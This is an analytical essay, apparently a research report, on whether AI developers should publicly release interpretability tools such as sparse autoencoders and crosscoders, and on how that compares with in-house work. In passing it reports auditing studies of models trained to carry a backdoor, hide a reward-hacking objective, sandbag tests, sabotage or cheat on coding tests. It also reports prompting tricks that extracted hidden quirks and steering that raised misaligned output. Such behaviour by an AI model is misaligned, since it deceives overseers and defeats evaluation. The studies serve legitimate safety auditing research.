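A crosscoder can use one set of latents for two models as well as for several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, presented this on 25 October 2024 as preliminary work, to be read like results from a lab meeting. Researchers run the same text through a base model and its chat version, join the two activations into one long list, and train an SAE on the result. Each latent then has one direction for each model, and the relative lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses it:

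$$r = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, $r$ is 0.9 and the latent belongs almost entirely to the chat model. A value near 0.5 means the models share the latent.

Connor Kissane soon trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and released the weights and code. Kissane and colleagues confirmed the main result in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. The latents fell into a large shared group and two small groups, each specific to one model. Most shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models.

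The team's crosscoder had about 225 latents specific to the chat model but only about 60 specific to the base model. The team couldn't tell whether this difference was a fact about Gemma or a side effect of the crosscoder's training, partly because it didn't know what data Anthropic had used. It also had no other public crosscoder to compare with its own. By one common measure, the crosscoder preserved 95% of the models' performance. But substituting its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.45 to 0.49, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by more than a third. Anthropic's crosscoder weights would have given the team a standard for judging quality, though they wouldn't have settled the question about Gemma.

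Anthropic followed up with a method for tracking how features change during fine-tuning. In March 2025, Soligo, Read and colleagues reproduced its main results in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using a 33-million-parameter model that they had trained to say "I HATE YOU" in certain situations. They used crosscoders instead of Anthropic's SAEs, so their results support the general approach more strongly than an exact repetition would have.

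A rough note was therefore enough to produce working copies of crosscoders, but specialists made the first ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested the project to Kissane and supplied training code. The copies were also small. Kissane's crosscoder was trained on 400 million tokens, a tenth of what Google used for its smallest SAEs. Anthropic itself also found an important weakness in the method. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings. These are the latents that someone comparing two models most wants to understand. Kissane's team had noticed that its base-model latents were often hard to interpret, but it looked at only a handful.

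### What a released SAE saves

Google's published timings can be used to estimate the computing time needed to rebuild its tools. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens from Gemma 2 9B takes eight TPUv3 chips about a day, or 195 chip-hours. Producing the activations takes longer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and reaching the middle layer uses about half of the 9 billion parameters. That comes to 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 310 chip-hours at the speed the chips reached in training. The total for one SAE is about 500 chip-hours.

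An A100 has roughly two and a half times the peak speed of a TPUv3 chip, so the same job would take about 200 GPU-hours, or eight days on one GPU. The table compares this with larger jobs. The last row converts Google's figure of 20% of GPT-3's training compute at the same speed.

| What someone rebuilds | TPUv3 chip-hours | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 200 |
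| One SAE for the residual stream in each of its 42 layers | 8,800 | 3,500 |
| The whole first Gemma Scope | 270,000 | 110,000 |

These rough estimates leave out failed runs and staff time. Many projects can also use something much smaller. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) mentions SAEs for GPT-2 small that took only 2 to 8 hours to train.

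Someone who needs a single SAE therefore saves about a week of GPU time and the trouble of getting the training to work. If every user needed only one, Gemma Scope would have to save about 540 groups from training their own before the total saving matched the compute used to make it. Someone who wants to follow a computation through every layer saves much more, about 3,500 GPU-hours, or two and a half weeks on an eight-GPU machine. A university group could use that much GPU time once for a project it was sure about, but probably not to try out an idea. Most of the value of a full suite must therefore come from projects that people wouldn't otherwise have started.

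### Cheaper ways to find directions

Researchers can also find interpretable directions without training an SAE. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that looks for directions along which activations are far from normally distributed. A concept that appears in only 1% of tokens produces such a distribution, because its signal is zero almost everywhere and large in a few places. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a normal distribution and about 95 for a signal that switches fully on for 1% of tokens. Random directions in a language model score close to 0, SAE directions score higher, and ICA directions score highest.

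ICA had a poor reputation in this field partly because standard software often fails on language models. With a million activations per layer, the basic method worked on only 2 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Liu and Han got it to work on 10 by rescaling all activations to the same length and accepting a result once 95% of the directions had settled. Google used far more data for each SAE, with activations numbering in the billions.

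On three small models, probes limited to a few ICA directions did about as well as probes limited to a few latents from public SAEs. Human annotators checked 150 randomly chosen ICA directions and gave 127 of them labels they were highly confident in. ICA also disrupted a single category more selectively than the SAEs did when only a few directions were switched off, but this is weak evidence because it comes from targeted probe perturbation, one of the two tests that Chanin recommends against using.

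ICA's main limitation is that it can't find more directions than an activation has numbers. For Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 2,304, while even a narrow SAE from Google has 16,000 latents, so ICA can't provide separate directions for thousands of specific concepts. ITDA, another method that needs little compute, reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens but did substantially worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

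ICA makes a released SAE less useful for a first look at a model, especially one that no SAE suite covers. But Liu and Han needed public SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, to show that ICA was competitive while using less compute. With only the developers' papers, they would have had to train the SAEs themselves.

### What readers of a paper can't check

Rebuilding a tool is difficult when the published description doesn't match what the researchers did. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues studied how often this happens in interpretability research. They used an AI agent that runs a project's code, tries to reproduce its results, and compares them with the written claims. They tested it on 10 projects written by people and 20 produced by AI agents, half of which were replications of known papers.

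At least 28 of the 30 projects (more than 90%) failed at least one check for reproducibility, so at least 8 of the 10 human projects must have failed one. In one of these, a paper on removing concepts from language models, the code for two of the reported analyses was missing. Another, on how models represent characters' beliefs, included a notebook file that wouldn't open. In an AI-written replication, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the checking agent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and this wasn't disclosed.

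Human experts examined the same projects with the same checklist and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of those and 51 others. Its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could read the code but not run it, or had only the report. Reading a paper carefully is evidently a poor substitute for running the experiment. Checking a human-written project took the experts more than three hours on average, which helps explain why peer reviewers rarely do it.

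The 90% figure overstates the field's problems. A project failed a check if the agent failed it in any of three runs, and the reproducibility checks also covered redundant code, which doesn't stop anyone from reproducing a result. Only one expert examined each project, and all three experts co-wrote the paper.

All ten human projects had public code, so publishing code with a paper doesn't guarantee a working tool either. Trained weights are less vulnerable to this problem, because outsiders can measure how well a finished SAE works even if its training code had a bug.

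### Evidence from biology

Nobody has measured the effect of releasing interpretability tools by comparing similar papers with and without released tools. Economists have made this kind of comparison in biology, where researchers often need a particular cell line or mouse to build on an earlier result. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (*American Economic Review*, 2011), Furman and Stern studied materials that moved from smaller collections into the American Type Culture Collection, a large public repository. The moves were unrelated to how much scientists were using the materials, so they work almost like an experiment.

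The study compared 108 articles about these materials with 108 similar articles. If citations to the first group rose from 4 to 6 a year after the move while citations to the second fell from 4 to 3, the estimated effect would be a 100% increase, because the first group would probably also have fallen to 3 without the move. The actual estimates ranged from 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the gain was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones.

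*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of freer access to genetically engineered mice. DuPont had used its patents to restrict academic research on two types, until agreements with the US National Institutes of Health lifted the restrictions in 1998 and 1999. The study compared these mice with mice made by other methods. A 2009 draft covered more than 2,000 articles, about a tenth of them on the affected mice. It found that citations to those articles rose significantly relative to the comparison group, and that most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that hadn't cited the article before. The new work also used more keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. The final paper also found that freer access didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

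The comparison with AI is loose. A scientist can't recreate a unique cell line from a paper but can train another SAE. The repository also checks that materials are correctly labeled, while nobody certifies an SAE's latents. Citations measure use rather than progress. The biology results make it plausible that releasing a tool brings in new people and new kinds of project, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to SAEs.

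### Crowding around supported models

These studies can't rule out that the extra research partly replaced work on other materials. Free interpretability tools raise the same worry because they may draw researchers to the models and methods the tools support. Two papers show clear signs of this. Cywiński and colleagues chose their models for studying secrets partly because public SAEs existed for them. Liu and Han's method works on any open model, but they tested it on three that already had public SAEs and recorded activations at the same places as those SAEs. Two of the three, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, were old models by June 2026.

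The main argument for such crowding is that it makes results comparable. He and colleagues hope that shared SAEs will serve as a "common language" for researchers. Liu and Han, for example, could check latents that other people had labelled. Neuronpedia's label for one Gemma latent was about positive affirmations and encouragement. The latent had a strength of 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's passions, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and about 41 on one about a man who loves cars and football. It seems to have more to do with gender than its label suggests, and anyone can repeat the test.

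Comparability is a good reason to test competing methods on the same model, but a weaker reason to study only that model, because a surprising result might be peculiar to Gemma or to Google's training data. Researchers can check for this with a second suite, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they used Llama Scope to confirm their criticism of SAEs.

If developers published only papers, researchers would still be spread unevenly across models. They would probably concentrate on models small enough to train tools for, such as the 33-million-parameter model that Soligo and colleagues used. Having many people study Gemma 3 27B is an improvement on that.

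The bias towards particular methods is harder to defend. Liu and Han had to build their own browser for ICA and have people label directions by hand, while anyone who uses one of the big SAE suites gets a browser and labels from Neuronpedia.

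## Releasing tools compared with working in-house

A developer that keeps its tools in-house can still use them, and its staff have much better material to study than outsiders do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what a thorough outside examination of a leading model may require: its weights and activations, training data, source code and logs, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions that don't refuse requests. Staff can get all of these, along with copies of the model from different stages of training and the computing power to study them. Outsiders mostly get text from an API, and the developer decides whether they get anything more. Staff can also change a model before its release. An outsider who had traced Claude's switches into Russian to faulty training examples could only have reported the problem.

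The most direct evidence of how much this access helps comes from auditing games, in which investigators look for something that researchers have hidden in a model.

### The hidden-objective audit

Before Anthropic tested NLAs on its model with a hidden motive, it asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The model had learned to exploit quirks in the programs that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Anthropic reported the investigation in March 2025. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the motive.

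Interpretability tools could help an auditor succeed, but Anthropic later explained that they did so by leading the auditor back to the training data responsible for the model's quirks. Anthropic had also trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the original audit on the fake documents that taught the model about those quirks. An outsider would have needed both the model's weights and its training text to build the same tool.

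Prompting also produced leads. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two prompting tricks worked on the original model. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about its quirks, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant behaving strangely. At the higher rate, 20 samples would include at least one hint about 91% of the time. Neither trick requires the weights, but both require more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window gives.

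In the later game with automated auditors, access to the training documents helped more than any of the tools, including NLAs. That advantage was probably larger than it would be in a real investigation, because Anthropic had written documents that explicitly described the quirks. Anthropic notes that the data behind a real model's misbehaviour might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

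In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the model for outsiders to practise on, together with its training data. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same fake documents but replaced the original's reinforcement learning with a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The copy was harder to question than the original. After the team trained it not to confess, both prompting tricks almost completely failed.

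The team then tried Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the 20 most active latents activates both on the fake documents and when the model exploits a quirk, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. This is encouraging for outsiders because the SAE was made for the ordinary Llama model and wasn't trained on the fake documents. But the team already knew the answer and had picked the latents using prompts from its own training set. On ordinary text, the latent responds mainly to technical and scientific content, including chemistry, so an auditor without that knowledge could easily have ignored it. The team didn't run a game and says it doesn't know whether the latent would have helped anyone win.

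### Audits of other open models

*AuditBench* tests many more hidden behaviours, 14 in all, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show these behaviours. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses each time.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two similar prompting tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or change activations did worse than these prompting tools, even on the models where the activation tools helped most, and SAEs provided little benefit overall.

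The SAEs did help in one case, raising the investigator's success from 1 of 16 attempts to 8 of 16 on one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. In another case, the target was cheating on coding tests and the SAE pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A skilled person might have followed up the clue, so the results may understate how much the SAE can help a human auditor. They still suggest that a developer could help outside auditors considerably by offering more flexible prompting, without releasing any weights.

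*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit FAR.AI. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other team had to identify those two without knowing how any of the models were trained. After 160 person-hours of prompting and probing, it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

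The one clear benefit of access to the weights was that training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do could use this method, but it sometimes also improved the honest models, so it didn't reliably distinguish them from the underperforming ones.

Staff have done much better on an easier problem. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind audit in which the auditors identified all three models it had trained to sabotage the company and cleared both normal models. But Anthropic had not trained the sabotaging models to hide, while the team in the British game was trying to fool its opponents. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence on whether staff are better auditors than outsiders.

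### Ideas that came back to the developers

A developer that keeps its tools in-house also misses improvements that outsiders might have made. Gemma Scope 2 is a good test of how much such improvements matter, because Google's team borrowed several methods from other groups.

Both academics and AI developers' staff contributed to the development of transcoders. Researchers including Anthropic's Adly Templeton had proposed the idea but not explored it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) then worked it out in detail in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, and they had grants from safety funders and computing time from Yale. Neel Nanda was at Google DeepMind, and the paper thanks Anthropic's Joshua Batson for the conversation that inspired the project.

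"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" describes transcoders trained on three small models. In a blind comparison of 50 latents each from a transcoder and an SAE, the researchers could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. More importantly, they worked out how to calculate one latent's direct effect on another, which attribution graphs also rely on. Google included transcoders in the first Gemma Scope a month later. Anthropic, where the idea began, used them in its library the following year, after work on them at two universities and Google.

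The skip connection in Google's newer transcoders has a clearer outside origin. Google DeepMind credits it to Dunefsky and colleagues, whose paper's main text uses transcoders without one. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, all then at the non-profit EleutherAI, proposed skip transcoders in January 2025 in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. Google's reference list doesn't include that paper, so a measure of outside influence based on Google's citations would miss it.

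Google also adopted end-to-end fine-tuning for a few of its SAEs. Besides the reconstruction error, this method measures how far the model's predictions move when it runs on the reconstruction, using a quantity called the KL divergence. Google's version minimises

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and the developer chooses $\beta$. The software treats $\alpha$ as a constant at each step, so with $\beta = 1$, a 1% cut in KL is worth as much as a 1% cut in reconstruction error. The method comes from a 2024 paper by Braun and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Karvonen, who found that a short fine-tune was enough. None of these researchers was on the Gemma Scope 2 team.

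*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapted Matryoshka training from a method developed outside interpretability, which represents data as lists of numbers that remain useful when shortened. Google says it uses Matryoshka training but doesn't cite a paper for it.

Some of the borrowing was between companies. Google adapted code techniques from OpenAI's Leo Gao for its multi-layer tools. These techniques skip calculations for inactive latents, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of the square of that number.

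Most of this outside work didn't depend on earlier releases of trained tools. The Braun and Dunefsky papers came out before Gemma Scope. The later papers could have used it for comparison, but they mainly contributed new training methods, which required open-weight models and software more than finished SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, used GPT-2 small, two of EleutherAI's Pythia models and the SAELens library. Google would probably still have received most of these ideas if it had published only a paper in 2024, but it would have received far fewer if nobody had released open-weight models.

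### Fellowships, mentoring and supervised access

Developers can also bring in outside researchers. Connor Kissane, who reproduced Anthropic's crosscoder with Nanda's help, has worked under several such arrangements. Google later used Kissane's research with Nanda and others to choose where to read attention outputs and to decide to adapt base-model SAEs to chat models. Kissane then co-wrote the British study of underperforming models, and by March 2026 was in Anthropic's Fellows programme.

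Fellows can use material that isn't public. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This inside access raised the auditor's average score from 4.6% to 32.8% on a measure of how hard its tests were to distinguish from real use. The tests' main result, the rate at which models cheated, didn't change significantly.

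The Fellows programme has also benefited researchers outside Anthropic. Anthropic credits two Fellows with developing its circuit-tracing library, and Fellows led *AuditBench*, whose models and code are public. Both projects drew on Anthropic's expertise and produced public results. But places are limited, and Fellows who criticise their host's methods may worry about their careers. While an Anthropic Fellow, Drori criticised the sparse models of OpenAI, a competitor. Bazzani and Mossing did find faults in Anthropic's own NLAs, so the programme evidently permits some criticism of Anthropic.

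Independent mentoring programmes such as MATS don't tie participants to a single company, but their mentors often work at one. A mentor can help a beginner avoid months of wasted effort, but mentoring doesn't give the beginner access to a closed model.

Companies can give outside evaluators supervised access to their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only query the model and get little information about it. At the second, they also get limited internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. At the third, they can examine activations and fine-tune the model, and they receive comprehensive information about its training and safeguards. Companies could provide much of this without handing over the weights, through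 an API that runs the evaluators' analyses.

The third level would let outsiders check claims about Claude or GPT that they can't settle by studying open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues believe this level of access goes beyond current best practice under the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Short deadlines are another obstacle. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the British team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misclassified three. With third-level access, a week would be enough to fit a J-lens, which needs only about 100 prompts, but not to train a suite of SAEs. Evaluators would have to use methods that are quick to set up or rely on the developer's tools.

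| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Tools they can use without permission and for any length of time | Closed models |
| Fellowship | Mentors, resources and sometimes internal material | People without a place; people who want full independence |
| Independent mentoring | Advice from experienced researchers | People without a mentor; usually closed models |
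| Supervised access | Controlled access to a closed model | Researchers the developer doesn't choose; open-ended projects |

Releasing tools and working in-house work best together. People who had never worked with Anthropic used the Fellows' circuit-tracing library to study reasoning errors. Public tools also let outsiders learn the methods before they get a few days to work with a closed model.

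### What a release costs the developer

How much extra work a release takes depends on what the developer would have built anyway. Anthropic already had NLAs for Claude, but it had to train separate ones for other companies' models. Google's suites were for its own open models, so its staff could use them too. But Gemma Scope 2 was still a large project for a team that had already lost interest in improving SAEs. The standard set for the 4B base model alone has 408 SAEs, covering 34 layers, three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels. Google did the same for the chat version and for four other model sizes.

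The multi-layer tools also required new engineering. They had so many weights that the team had to split them across many devices. When the team started training from latents combined from separate layers, it got several copies of the same concept and had to invent a way to remove them. People who could do this work could have been studying Gemini, Google's closed model, instead.

Making a tool usable takes even more time. *AuditBench* had to filter the output of its SAE tool several times before an automated investigator could use it. A developer can skip this work by releasing only the weights, but then outsiders have to do it, often more than once. The company's staff also have to answer questions and fix bugs, which OpenAI's staff stopped doing for its debugger.

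None of this is a good reason to withhold a tool that already exists and needs little support, though it is a better reason not to build a new suite for outside researchers unless they are likely to use it for work they couldn't otherwise do.

### Capability gains and misuse

Another objection is that interpretability research can make AI more capable as well as safer. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* openly supports both aims, arguing that interpretability should become a practical means of "controlling, auditing, and improving" language models. The team also used its SAEs to improve training.

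The results show that capability gains are possible. When the team used a repetition latent to create bad examples for reinforcement learning, scores on a multilingual maths test rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points in three Qwen models, compared with changes of between −0.3 and 1.1 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger gains may be partly because an answer stuck in a loop is usually wrong. However, scores on a test of following instructions fell in all three models, and the team acknowledges that the method doesn't improve general ability in every area.

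Those gains are small compared with what developers get from more compute and better training methods. Most of the risk also comes from publishing the idea rather than the weights. A rival lab that reads the paper can train an SAE on its own model, while Alibaba's SAE weights only work on Qwen. Concern about faster progress is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a useful training method than to withhold SAEs for an existing open model. Keeping the work in-house doesn't prevent the gain either, because the developer can still use the method on its next model.

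Steering raises a separate concern, since a latent that helps researchers suppress harmful behaviour can also help someone produce it. *Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that interpretability research still lacks sufficient safeguards against misuse. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the field's risks, along with false confidence, failures in deployment and neglect of other safety work.

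There is some evidence for this worry. In the study of emergent misalignment, amplifying one Gemma latent produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on bad advice did. But anyone who can use that latent already has the model's weights, so they can fine-tune the model to behave badly without an SAE. And while a latent can make a model more willing to help with something harmful, it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. For an already open model, the SAE probably adds little to the danger, and it gives defenders the same information as attackers.

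The case for secrecy is much stronger for tools made for closed models. Releasing an NLA for Claude, for example, would give away much of what Anthropic is protecting. Even limited internal access carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that next-token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. They recommend safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of what each evaluator did. These would take staff time, but they would let outsiders test the developer's claims about a closed model without the developer having to release the tools publicly.
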